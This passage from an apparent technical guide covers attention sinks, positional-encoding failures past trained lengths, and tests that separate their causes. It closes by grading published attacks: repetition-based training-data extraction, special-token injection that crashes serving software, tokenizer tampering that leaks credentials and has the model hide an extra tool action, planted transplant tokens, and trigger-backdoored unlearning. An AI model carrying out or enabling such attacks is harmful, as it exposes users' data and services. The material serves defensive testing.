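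A weaker version of this idea fixes b at zero, so that exp(b) is 1. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way and found that it still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 18.0 with four of them in the cache and 29,214 with none. Since the extra term can't grow, a head can attend to almost nothing only by making all its other scores strongly negative, about −6 each in the example with eight tokens. Using the first token was evidently easier to learn. A learned sink token worked better, with a perplexity of 18.0 when the cache kept only that token and the recent text.

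Alibaba's Qwen team kept softmax unchanged and added a gate after it. The gate multiplies each entry of a head's output o by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token x:

$$o_i' = \operatorname{sigmoid}(W x_i) \odot o_i$$

W is a learned matrix and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A head whose output isn't needed can spread its attention evenly over the text and then close the gate. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sinks in models trained with this gate on 3.5 trillion tokens, far more than in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The gated models also performed better than the standard ones. The paper attributes this partly to the gate being nearly closed most of the time.

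The attention weights in these Qwen models still sum to one, yet the sinks are gone. The sum-to-one rule therefore leads to sinks only when a head has no other way to switch itself off.

Not every gate will have this effect. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* describes how gates and learned biases can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The Qwen gate acts on the output of attention and depends on the current token, and a gate placed elsewhere may behave differently. A tester should therefore run the sink measurement even on a model that has a gate.

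Softpick, proposed in 2025, changes softmax itself:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ e^{s_{ij}}-1)}{\sum_{m\le i}\left|e^{s_{im}}-1\right|}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A token with a score of zero or less gets no weight, so if all eight content tokens score 0, the head does nothing and needs no sink. Negative scores still count in the denominator, so if one token scores 1 and three score −1, the first gets a weight of 48% and the others get none. Softpick's developers reported no sinks in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. No major released model appears to use Softpick.

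The gate is the most widely used in practice. Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next in 2025, and the Qwen3.5 models of 2026 appear to follow the same design. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the attention functions of GPT-6 or the current Claude models, so outsiders can't tell whether they have sinks. With an open model, the tester can check the attention function by looking at the names and sizes of the weights. In gpt-oss, each attention layer has a short list called "sinks" with one number per head. In Qwen3-Next, the query matrix of each softmax layer is twice the usual size because it also produces the gate.

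## Testing how positional encodings fail

GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, so it can't process a 1,025th token. Most current models have no such hard limit and accept texts longer than any in their training data, but their answers may be nonsense. How badly a model fails depends on both its positional encoding and its training texts, and a tester needs several experiments to separate the two effects.

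### Four ways to handle position

GPT-2 learns a table of position vectors and adds them to the token embeddings, a design known as learned absolute positions. A position that never occurred in training has no useful vector, and positions beyond the end of the table have no vector.

ALiBi leaves the embeddings alone and subtracts a penalty from each attention score. The penalty grows with the distance between the tokens:

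$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)$$

Each head has its own fixed m. With m = 0.1, the score of a token 10 places back drops by 1, which divides its unnormalized weight by about 2.7. The formula can be applied at any distance, but a very long text produces penalties larger than any in training.

A model can also do without a positional encoding. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that one layer of a left-to-right model can recover each token's position. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start token a weight of 1/t at position t, and the model can compute t from that weight.

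RoPE, the most common choice, splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair. With d coordinates per head and a base B, pair i turns by θ_i radians per token, so at position t the pair (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁′, x₂′):

$$\theta_i = B^{-2i/d}, \qquad x_1' = x_1\cos(t\theta_i) - x_2\sin(t\theta_i), \qquad x_2' = x_2\cos(t\theta_i) + x_1\sin(t\theta_i)$$

The pairs are numbered from 0 to d/2 − 1. The attention score between a query at position t and a key at position s is then

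$$s_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i \|q_i\|\,\|k_i\|\cos\big((t-s)\,\theta_i + \varphi_i\big)$$

where φ_i is the angle between the two pairs before the rotation. Only the distance t − s appears in the formula. Moving both tokens 100 places further along turns both by the same amount and leaves the score unchanged.

### A worked example

Take a model with 128 coordinates per head, a base of 10,000 and training texts of 4,096 tokens. It has 64 pairs, which turn at very different speeds:

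| Pair | Turn per token | Total at 4,096 tokens | Total at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 57.3° | 652 turns | 1,304 turns |
| 32 | 0.57° | 6.5 turns | 13 turns |
| 46 | 0.076° | 313° | 626° |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.0066° | 27° | 54° |

The fast pairs pass through every angle many times in training, so a longer text adds no new angles for them. The slowest pair turns no further than 27° in training but reaches 54° at 8,192 tokens, an angle the model has had no chance to learn. Eighteen of the 64 pairs, numbers 46 to 63, never complete a turn in training. According to *Beyond Real* (2025), a pair needs a full turn in training for the model to be trained on the whole range of sine and cosine values.

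*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) attributes the failure to large position numbers, which produce rotations the model never trained on. But in the paper's own formula, position affects the attention score only through the distance between tokens. A short passage at positions 8,000 to 8,100 contains no distance above 100, so the model should read it normally. The failure starts when two tokens are further apart than any in training.

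### What happens past the trained length

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, measured perplexity on scientific papers of increasing length:

| Model | Encoding | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8,500 |
| GPT-J | RoPE | 3.9 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 5.5 | 250 | 1,100 |

Llama 2's developers trained it on 4,096 tokens and GPT-J's on 2,048, and each model collapses at the next length in the table. MPT-7B collapses too, so ALiBi is no guarantee against length failure. (The paper gives MPT-7B a training length of 4K, but its developers reported 2,048 tokens, which fits the result better.)

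Han and colleagues name three causes: distances that never occurred in training, more tokens competing for attention, and programs dropping the first tokens from the cache. Their remedy caps all distances at the trained maximum and lets each token attend only to the start of the text and the most recent part. This lowered Llama 2's perplexity at 8K tokens to 3.3. But the remedy removes the unfamiliar distances and the extra tokens together, so the improvement doesn't show which of them had raised the perplexity.

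Newer models can fail just as badly. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which has a native limit of 32,768 tokens, on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks such as finding facts and tracking variables. The model scored 61% at 64K tokens, 20% at 96K and 3% at 128K.

### Why small experiments disagree

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared how well models with different positional encodings generalize to inputs longer than those seen in training. They trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. For most tasks, the training examples had lengths up to 20 and the test examples up to 40. RoPE and the original transformer's sine and cosine encoding generalized poorly, and ALiBi came in the middle. A model with no positional encoding did as well as or better than the best explicit method, which was the one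 used in Google's T5 model, a learned penalty for each distance between tokens.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) judged RoPE much more favourably in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head on sequences of length 8 to 16 to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end. When the target was one place back, accuracy at length 48 was 83% with RoPE and about 7% with learned absolute positions, compared with 5% for guessing. The RoPE head's average attention was always highest at the correct distance. On a similar task, a two-layer model with four heads and RoPE reached 100% accuracy at length 48.

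They also proved why the rule transfers. If a head has learned to prefer the token three places back, RoPE gives that distance the same score in a text of any length. However, the target's share of the attention shrinks, because every extra token adds something to the softmax denominator. If the target scores μ points above each of the other tokens, its weight in a text of L tokens is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,e^{-\mu}}$$

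With μ = 10, the target receives 84% of the attention at 4,096 tokens, 73% at 8,192 and only 14% at 131,072.

The two papers disagree mostly because they use different tasks. In Singh and colleagues' task, the target is always the same distance away, however long the text. In list copying, the distance grows with the list. A model trained on 20-word lists has only had to look about 20 places back for each word, but copying a 40-word list requires it to look about 40 places back. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealized attention model handles longer texts if each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens and those tokens are nearby. Singh and colleagues' task meets both conditions. List copying meets the first, since each word depends on only one earlier token, but not the second,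 since that token is further back in longer lists.

The set-ups differ too. Kazemnejad and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every token was correct, so a model with 99% accuracy per token would get only 67% of 40-token answers right. The two papers also use "absolute positions" to mean different things. Kazemnejad and colleagues used the sine and cosine pattern because a table of learned vectors has no entries for unseen positions.

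Neither experiment helps much to explain Llama 2's collapse. The unfamiliar angles are a much better explanation for a sudden failure than dilution, which Singh and colleagues suggest is how large RoPE models degrade. Dilution is gradual. In the example above, doubling the text from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens reduces the target's share of attention by 11 percentage points, which can't plausibly raise perplexity from 3.8 to 8,500.

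### How much depends on the training examples

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept RoPE and changed the training tasks. A small model trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When they also trained it on related tasks, such as subtraction, with numbers of up to 32 digits, it could add longer numbers without having been trained on any long additions. Results varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting values.

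In a control experiment, the longer task was to copy the first of the two numbers. This exposed the model to longer inputs but did not improve its addition. So besides seeing longer distances, the model needs practice using them for a similar task. General training on text seems to help too. Cai and colleagues taught addition to a 360-million-parameter language model at different stages of its pretraining, and the later the stage, the better it handled longer numbers.

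### Extending the context

Most remedies for length failure slow the rotation so that a longer text stays within the familiar angles. To stretch the example model from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, a developer can choose among these:

| Method | Fastest pair, per token | Pair 46, total | Slowest pair, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 57.3° | 313° | 27° |
| No change | 57.3° | 626° | 54° |
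| Position interpolation | 28.6° | 313° | 27° |
| Base raised to about 20,200 | 57.3° | 377° | 27° |
| YaRN | 57.3° | 313° | 27° |

Position interpolation divides every position by two. This keeps each total angle within its trained maximum, but it also halves the angle between neighbouring tokens, so the model has more difficulty telling them apart.

A larger base slows the slowest pairs most and leaves the fastest unchanged. A base of about 20,200 brings the slowest pair back to 27°, but the pairs in between still rotate somewhat too far. Pair 46, for example, reaches 377°, so it passes through the angles from 313° to 360° for the first time.

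YaRN treats the pairs differently according to how far they turned in training. With its usual settings, it keeps the speed of the 21 pairs that completed more than 32 turns, halves the speed of the 18 that never completed one, and slows the 25 in between by intermediate amounts. It also sharpens attention slightly to counter dilution.

Developers can also choose a large base before training, but a large base alone doesn't extend the context. The first Llama 3 models have a base of 500,000 and a training length of 8,192 tokens. The slowest pair turns only about 1° over the training length and 9° over 64K tokens, yet Tang, Wang and colleagues measured a RULER score of zero for the 8B model at 64K.

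Jet-Long, the paper's own method, keeps exact positions for tokens up to 2,048 places apart, while more distant tokens share position numbers in groups. The example model would use groups of two at 8,192 tokens and larger groups for longer texts. Within a distant group, RoPE doesn't encode which token came first. Jet-Long also processes prompts 7% to 12% more slowly than ordinary attention on the same software.

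Tang, Wang and colleagues compared several methods without further training on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a native limit of 256K tokens:

| Method | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.7% | 67.2% | 26.8% |
| Larger base, adjusted to the text length | 74.9% | 69.8% | 53.0% |
| YaRN | 62.2% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| Jet-Long | 74.7% | 72.0% | 64.0% |

YaRN more than doubles the score at 1M tokens but lowers it by 12 points at 256K, a length the model already handled without it. At 512K, the model still scores lower with YaRN than without it. The cause is YaRN's fixed setting, which slows the rotation even for texts that fit in the model's original context window. A tester who finds a YaRN setting in a configuration file should compare scores on shorter texts with and without it, unless the developers trained the model with that setting. Jet-Long's own developers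 reported its lead, so an independent comparison would be useful.

A more radical remedy is to leave RoPE out of some or all attention layers, as NVIDIA did in Nemotron Nano 2. These layers have no rotation angles, so long inputs cannot produce unfamiliar ones, but attention is still spread over more tokens as the input grows. The change usually requires training from scratch or extensive further training, so it is mainly an option for new models.

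### A trade-off within the trained length

RoPE can also cause errors at familiar distances. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe two kinds. In a semantic reversal, a query prefers one key to another at one distance but not at a different distance. Suppose the relevant key leads an irrelevant one by

$$D(m) = \cos m + 0.5$$

at distance m, where the cosine comes from the fastest pair and the 0.5 from a very slow one. At distance 0 the lead is 1.5. At distance 3 it is −0.49, so the head prefers the irrelevant key, and over a long text this happens at about a third of all distances.

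A head can avoid that error by relying on the slow pairs, but this leads to the other error, positional insensitivity. The slowest pair in the worked example turns by less than a hundredth of a degree per token, so a head that uses only such pairs can hardly distinguish neighbouring positions. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, a head can't avoid both errors beyond some text length. Their result concerns one comparison between attention scores in one head, whereas a model has many heads and can divide the work among them.

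They measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 49 long-text tasks. Reasoning tasks were more prone to reversals, while retrieval tasks were more prone to insensitivity. The tasks ranked similarly in the two models (a correlation of 0.66), although different companies had trained the models. This suggests that the encoding and the tasks matter more than the training data in these results. Three tasks that involve finding the item next to a target were an exception, ranking among the most prone to reversals in Qwen but much lower in Llama.

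Wu, Du and Peng then weakened or strengthened the fast pairs in selected heads. Accuracy rose by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama, and about two thirds of the settings improved. These gains are probably too high, because each task's figure is the best result from several strengths tried on the same examples. Picking the best result would often show a small gain even if the changes had no real effect.

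### Rounding errors in BF16

In exact arithmetic, position affects RoPE scores only through the distance between tokens. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant binary digits, and rounding makes the scores depend slightly on absolute position too. Suppose one pair from a query and one from a key are both (1, 0) before rotation and turn by one radian per token. At positions 1 and 0, their dot product should be cos 1, or 0.5403, but rounding the rotated values to BF16 gives 0.5391. At positions 17 and 16, the distance is the same, but the rounded values give 0.5395.

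In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in Llama 2 7B. They ran 50 texts of 4,096 tokens through the model, changed only the starting position, and added up the differences in attention over all heads. Attention changed with the starting position in BF16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic, even when a shift of 2,000 positions moved much of the text past position 4,096. This is direct evidence that large position numbers do no harm by themselves.

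Nearly all the BF16 difference came from attention to the first token, and the difference in that token's scores grew with text length. A model with random weights showed a much smaller effect, so training makes the rounding problem worse. The first token is usually the attention sink, which may be why errors in its score matter so much.

It is less certain whether rounding harms the model's answers. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 128K-token sequences that contained several documents, with attention between documents blocked. They compared a version that restarted the position numbers at each document with one that numbered positions continuously through the whole sequence. The two should be equivalent with exact arithmetic, but the version with restarts scored better on RULER. Rounding is a plausible reason, though chance differences between training runs could also contribute,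 and Wang and colleagues call for further research.

### Weak use of the middle

Models often find a fact more reliably at the beginning or end of a long text than in the middle. This problem is called "lost in the middle", after a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. It can occur in texts well within the length the model was trained on, so unfamiliar rotation angles can't fully explain it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, examine how much of the bias comes from causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Imagine three tokens and heads that spread their attention evenly. After one layer, the third token draws equally on all three. But the second token's vector now contains part of the first, so in the next layer the third token receives the first one both directly and through the second:

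| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

They prove that with enough layers the first token's share approaches 100%, regardless of the text's content. Attention sinks are another effect of the same mask. By contrast, RoPE tends to favour nearby tokens within each layer, so a fact in the middle benefits from neither tendency.

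The proof leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the direct path that carries each token's own vector from layer to layer. Real models have both, so they don't forget everything but the first token, and the theory gives the direction of each influence but not its size. Wu, Wang and colleagues reproduce the weak middle in controlled experiments instead of deriving it, and they treat the training data as a third influence. That seems reasonable, since documents often state their subject at the start and the most recent sentences usually help most with predicting the next word, so models probably learn to attend to both ends. Nobody can yet say how much each influence contributes to the problem in a given model.

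### Running the tests

**Length sweep.** The tester first finds the model's original training length and turns off any extension method the model wasn't trained with. The tester then runs the model on texts 0.5, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 4 times that length, measuring perplexity on the same final passage and accuracy on a retrieval task each time. The retrieval task is needed because a model can predict the next word well from recent text alone.

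If the score collapses past the trained length, the tester repeats the sweep with a method that rescales positions. The weights stay the same, so any recovery suggests that the encoding caused part of the loss. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Jet-Long recovered over three quarters of the points lost between 256K and 1M tokens. The remaining loss could come from dilution, a lack of long training examples or flaws in the method. The collapse may not begin right at the limit, since this model lost only about 7 points when the length doubled.

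Leaving a gap in the position numbers helps a tester tell whether a model fails because of unfamiliar distances or because of the number of tokens. Golowich and colleagues describe a training method, PoSE, that splits a short text in two and gives the second part much higher position numbers. A tester can do the same with a trained model, for instance by putting a fact at position 100 and a question about it at position 8,000, with little text between them. If the model fails, the encoding is the likely cause. If it succeeds but then fails when real text fills the gap, the cause is either the extra tokens or too little training on long texts.

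In a shifted-position test, the tester runs the same text through the model several times with different starting positions, such as 0, 16 and 2,000, and compares the attention weights or output probabilities. Only the position numbers should change, because adding words in front would also change the content. The tester should run one starting position twice, since some GPU programs give slightly different results each time.

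With RoPE or ALiBi, the shift should make no difference. If it matters in BF16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic, the cause is rounding. If it matters in both, the software probably handles positions incorrectly. With learned absolute positions, some change is normal because each position has its own vector.

**Fact at varying depth.** The tester chooses a text length within the trained limit, moves an invented fact from the start to the end in steps of a tenth of the text, and asks the model about it at each position. Each position needs many trials with different facts and filler texts. With 50 trials and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so a 5-point dip could easily be chance. Asking the question with only the fact shows whether the model can answer it, and asking without the fact shows how often the model guesses right.

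If accuracy falls for facts in the middle of the context, the tester can use the position gap again, putting the fact directly before the question and increasing only the difference between their position numbers. A drop in accuracy implicates RoPE. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the mask, dilution or the training data. The tester can narrow these down with a second model that has the same encoding and number of layers but different training data. A very different accuracy curve in that model would point to the training data.

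| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Collapse past the trained length that rescaling positions largely repairs | Encoding: unfamiliar angles |
| Failure across a position gap with little text in it | Encoding |
| Gradual decline that starts within the trained length | Dilution or too few long training examples |
| Improvement after training on longer, related tasks with the encoding unchanged | Training data |
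| Change with the starting position in BF16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic | Rounding |
| Different depth curves in models with the same encoding and number of layers | Training data |

Users of a closed model can run the length sweep and the depth test with ordinary text, but they can't set position numbers or change the arithmetic. They can show, for example, that the model fails to retrieve facts from the middle of a 200,000-token document, but they can't determine whether RoPE is the cause.

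## Judging whether a shared quirk can be exploited

Most quirks of shared components cause ordinary mistakes, such as a misspelt username or a missed fact in a long document. A few also give an attacker something to use. The published attacks range from a text message that crashes a server to sabotage that only someone who trains the model can carry out. Four questions help a tester to grade them:

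- What access does the attacker need? Sending text is easy, getting a victim to install a file is harder, and controlling a model's training is harder still.
- Does one input work on many models, or does the attacker have to rebuild it for each?
- What harm follows: a wrong answer, an outage, or stolen data?
- Has anyone shown the attack outside a laboratory, on a live service or in actual misuse?

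The tester should also find out whether the weakness lies in the shared component, the surrounding software or one model's training, since this determines who can fix it. The answers can then be combined into a rough grade:

| Grade | Conditions |
|---|---|
| High | Anyone who can send input can cause serious harm, and someone has shown this on a live service or on released software |
| Medium | Researchers have shown serious harm, but the attacker must first get the victim to install a file or model |
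| Low | The attack fits only an unusual workflow, or the harm is small or unmeasured |

A grade applies to one deployment and one software version, and documented misuse would raise it by one step. Under these rules, the unsafe answers that Tang and colleagues obtained with glitch tokens rate low, because the effect of the tokens themselves is unknown. Attackers can also exploit differences in how a safety filter and a model split text to get harmful text past the filter.

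### Extracting training data by repetition

Chat training normally stops ChatGPT from continuing text as a base model would, so users rarely see what it has memorized. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got around this by asking it to repeat a single word forever. ChatGPT repeated the word several hundred times and then produced other text, which was often nonsense, but a small fraction was copied directly from the training data.

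*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on this attack, reports that ChatGPT produced training data 150 times as often under attack as in normal use. The ratio doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. The researchers also extracted training data from open models such as Pythia, but they developed the repetition method for ChatGPT, where earlier methods had not worked well enough.

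Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace the repetition failure to attention sinks. To the first attention layer, a long run of one word looks much like a first token, which can attend only to itself. Attention averages the tokens' values, and if all the values are equal, the average is that same value whatever the weights. Suppose k other tokens come before n copies of a word, and a head spreads its attention evenly. The other tokens then contribute

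$$\frac{k}{k+n}$$

of the result. With 5 other tokens and 500 copies, this is about 1%, so the last copy looks almost like a word standing alone at the start of a text.

Yona and colleagues prove that the difference disappears as the number of copies grows. Their proof covers position encodings that change only the queries and keys, such as RoPE. It doesn't apply to GPT-2, whose position vectors give copies of a word different value vectors.

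The model then handles the copies as it handles the first token. In Llama 2 7B, a pair of neurons in an early feed-forward block gives the copies very large values, and they receive about as much attention as the first token normally does. Turning off one of these neurons greatly reduced the large values for both the first token and the copies. This would also explain why Gu and colleagues found no sink on the first token in text made of one repeated token, because the first token doesn't stand out if every copy is a sink.

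The shared attention design makes this confusion possible, but its strength depends on the model. Yona and colleagues needed 450 repetitions to produce a sink in LLaMA 1, but 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 2, some words never produced one. The neurons involved also differ between models.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unexplained how sinks lead to leaked training data. They also studied open models, so we can only assume that their account applies to ChatGPT. Their main example of leakage comes from Pythia-12B, which wrote a paragraph about 3D printing after a run of repetitions. They say it rephrases a web page in the training data. Both passages explain that software slices a digital model into layers, but they share little wording, and a model could easily write this without having memorized the page.

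Yona and colleagues also found that different tokens can set off the same neurons if one attention head treats them alike. A filter that blocks repeated words would miss such inputs, but the researchers did not measure how often this variant succeeds.

The researchers' repair keeps a sink neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. Across three models and five benchmarks, it changed scores by −1.8 to +1.0 points. The researchers consider these changes negligible, although Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks. A developer has to find the right neuron in each model before applying the repair.

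The attack posed a high risk to ChatGPT in 2023 because any user could extract real training data from the live service. The leak required both text memorized in training and a way to make the model abandon its chat behaviour. Nobody can infer a newer model's leak rate from ChatGPT's, even if both use softmax attention, so a tester has to repeat the experiment on the newer model and check any unexpected text against the training data or the web.

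### Crashing servers with special tokens

Programs that serve image-reading models use special tokens as placeholders for images and videos. If the program also accepts these tokens from a user's text, it will look for an image that nobody sent. *Token Injection*, a Black Hat Europe 2025 talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues, showed that this can crash the server.

The flaw was demonstrated with two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma 3. A single text-only request stopped vLLM, a widely used serving program, and another stopped Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers. In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, one request left the program in a faulty state and the next crashed it. Since one server often handles many users, one sender can cut them all off.

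The talk's abstract, which Thinkst's *Token Injection* (2025) reproduces, also names SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI among the affected programs, and services from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenRouter. The slides list these responses to reports that Ding and colleagues sent in July and August 2025:

| Product or company | Response by the time of the talk |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Fixed |
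| Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA | Fixed |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI and Ollama | None |
| MLX | Not considered a vulnerability |
| Meta | Considered harmful only to the sender |

The fix for vLLM may have been incomplete. In May 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed versions 0.6.1 to 0.19.x as vulnerable and 0.20.0 as fixed. GCVE's *GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f* (2026), a security advisory, credits the two speakers from the Black Hat talk, so it probably concerns the same flaw. For testers, the version number is therefore a more reliable guide than the slides to whether an installation is vulnerable.

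OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) gives an official severity score of 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on the assumption that the attacker has a user account. That score suits a server that requires a login, but the same entry describes the attack as unauthenticated. Without the account requirement, the standard formula gives 7.5, or high, which suits a server open to anyone.

The weakness is in the serving software. The same programming mistake recurs across products, but model families use different placeholders, so an attacker has to adapt the request, even though Ding and colleagues call the attack universal. They also ran an automated search for ways to read or manipulate other users' conversations and found none, so their suggestion that the crashes could lead to more serious attacks is unproven.

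Hugging Face's setting for splitting special tokens into ordinary ones would offer some protection, but according to Ding and colleagues, almost no open model has it turned on, and serving programs fail to start when it is on. An operator can instead install the fixed version and remove or escape special tokens in user text. The risk is high for an unpatched server that accepts outside requests, although the only harm so far is an outage.

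### Altered tokenizer files

The tokenizer file maps a model's output IDs to text, so anyone who can edit it can change what the model appears to write without touching the weights. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), published by the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated this on Microsoft's Phi-4 by changing the text of one vocabulary entry at a time.

One change sent web requests through a server the attacker controlled. Another turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file. The most serious change added a hidden action to every tool call (the structured output that other software acts on) and sent the user's passwords and access keys to the attacker. The attacker's server replied with an instruction not to mention the extra action, and the model followed it.

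Divyanshu gives no success rates. The altered text appears whenever the model chooses that ID. Whether this causes harm depends on how often the model chooses the ID and what the connected software will run. The changes are sometimes visible to the user, as in the file-deletion example, where the model's reply named the substituted command.

The method works with the three common file formats Divyanshu discusses, SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF. He also warns that a tampered tokenizer will carry over to models fine-tuned from the original. He did not test this, but it is plausible because fine-tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged. A developer who downloads a clean tokenizer separately would avoid the problem. The same edit would alter a different token in a model with different token IDs, so an attacker has to adapt it to each vocabulary.

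An attacker has to introduce this fault, unlike a glitch token, which arises by itself. The attack works because developers load tokenizer files without checking them, and security tools tend to focus on malicious code and altered weights. A tester can compare the file's checksum with the original developer's. The round-trip test for unreachable tokens should also flag the altered entry, because its new text will normally encode to other IDs. The attack rates medium because it can expose credentials, but only after the victim has loaded the altered file.

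### A planted token that becomes active after a transplant

Developers sometimes give one model, called the base, tokens from another model, the donor. This is a vocabulary transplant, and it requires an embedding in the base for each new token. Common tools write the token's donor embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of tokens that both models have. They then apply the same weights β to the base model's embeddings:

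$$x_{\text{donor}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j\, d_j \qquad\qquad x_{\text{base}} = \sum_j \beta_j\, b_j$$

Here d_j and b_j are the embeddings of shared token j in the donor and base models. The same weights can produce very different vectors in the two models. Suppose two shared tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in the donor but (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base. A new token with weights 1 and −1 then gets the vector (0, −0.1) in the donor and (1, −1) in the base, which is about 14 times as long.

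Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, used this mismatch to plant a token that the donor almost never generates but the base generates often. The token's donor embedding has to point away from the directions that most affect the donor's output, but it doesn't have to be unusually short. The attacker chooses the token's text, which could be an insult, a hidden tag or something that makes the answer useless.

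The researchers tested every pairing of five small models as donor and base, using 256 prompts from each of three sets. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the planted token appeared in at least half of the base model's answers on at least one set, and in no more than 5% of the donor's answers on any set. Counting only the set where the attack worked best makes it look more reliable than an average would. In one example, the base model wrote nothing but the planted token. In another, the token appeared in 66% of answers but made up only 9% of the text, which remained readable.

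One donor, Gemma-2-2B, worked against 13 base models from five families. In eight of them, the planted token appeared in over 99% of answers, averaged over the three sets. It appeared in no more than 3% of the donor's own answers on any set. However, each base needed a different token. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare tokens for many popular models and publish them in one donor, but these tests planted only one token at a time. The results are therefore good evidence that the method transfers across base models, but not that a single token would work on all of them.

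The usual checks and repairs were unreliable. Magikarp, a scanner for suspicious tokens, missed the planted token in all 20 small-model pairs. Light fine-tuning suppressed the token mostly on prompts like those in the fine-tuning data, and the token still appeared in more than 87% of outputs when the models had to continue Wikipedia text. The project page for an earlier version, *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, makes the broader claim that the token survives fine-tuning.

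A developer can still detect a frequent token by generating text after the transplant and counting the new IDs. If the token appears in half of all answers, the chance that 20 independent answers all lack it is about one in a million. If it appears in 20% of answers, the chance is about 1%. The developer should use several kinds of prompt and count IDs instead of reading the answers, since the token may not be noticeable when displayed.

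The weakness is in the transplant software, and its severity depends on how the two models' embeddings differ. The attack is a low risk for most developers, because they never transplant a vocabulary, and a medium risk for those who accept tokens from an untrusted donor model.

### Hidden recovery after unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model forget certain data, such as a copyrighted book. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, trained models that appear to have forgotten the data but recall much of it when a secret phrase, or trigger, appears near the start of the prompt. The attacker has to control the unlearning process and the examples in it. The table shows their results, with higher scores meaning that the model remembers more:

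| Model and test | Original | After normal unlearning | Sabotaged, no trigger | Sabotaged, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLM-7B, word-for-word recall of books | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, word-for-word recall of news | 56.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, questions on hazardous biology | 67.1 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 58.1 |

The effect depends on the unlearning method. With a different method, the trigger raised Zephyr's score only from 29.1 to 38.7.

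Shang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to attention sinks. They found that triggers worked better at the start of the prompt than in the middle or at the end, and that ordinary hidden triggers showed no such difference. When they blocked all attention to the first eight tokens, word-for-word recall in ICLM-7B fell from 90.7 to 0.14. But the trigger is among those tokens, so blocking them also hides it from the rest of the prompt. A better test would block only the start token and leave the trigger visible.

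The attack worked on several models, but the attacker had to sabotage each one separately, so the weakness is mainly in the training process, though sinks may make it easier to exploit. The attacker already has the original model, so the attack gives them little new access to the forgotten data. It endangers people who rely on a claim that the data are gone, or who release the model because it passed a standard test. The risk is low in general, but medium for anyone who accepts an unlearned model from an untrusted provider. Those users can ask for tests with many possible triggers, though a model that passes could still respond to a trigger that wasn't tested.

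### Images that cause false descriptions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, altered images slightly so that models would describe objects, properties or relationships that were not there. They used four open models, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, and changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255. When they had full access to the target model, GPT-4 judged up to 75.7% of the words in a response to the altered images to be false. The responses stayed about the same length.

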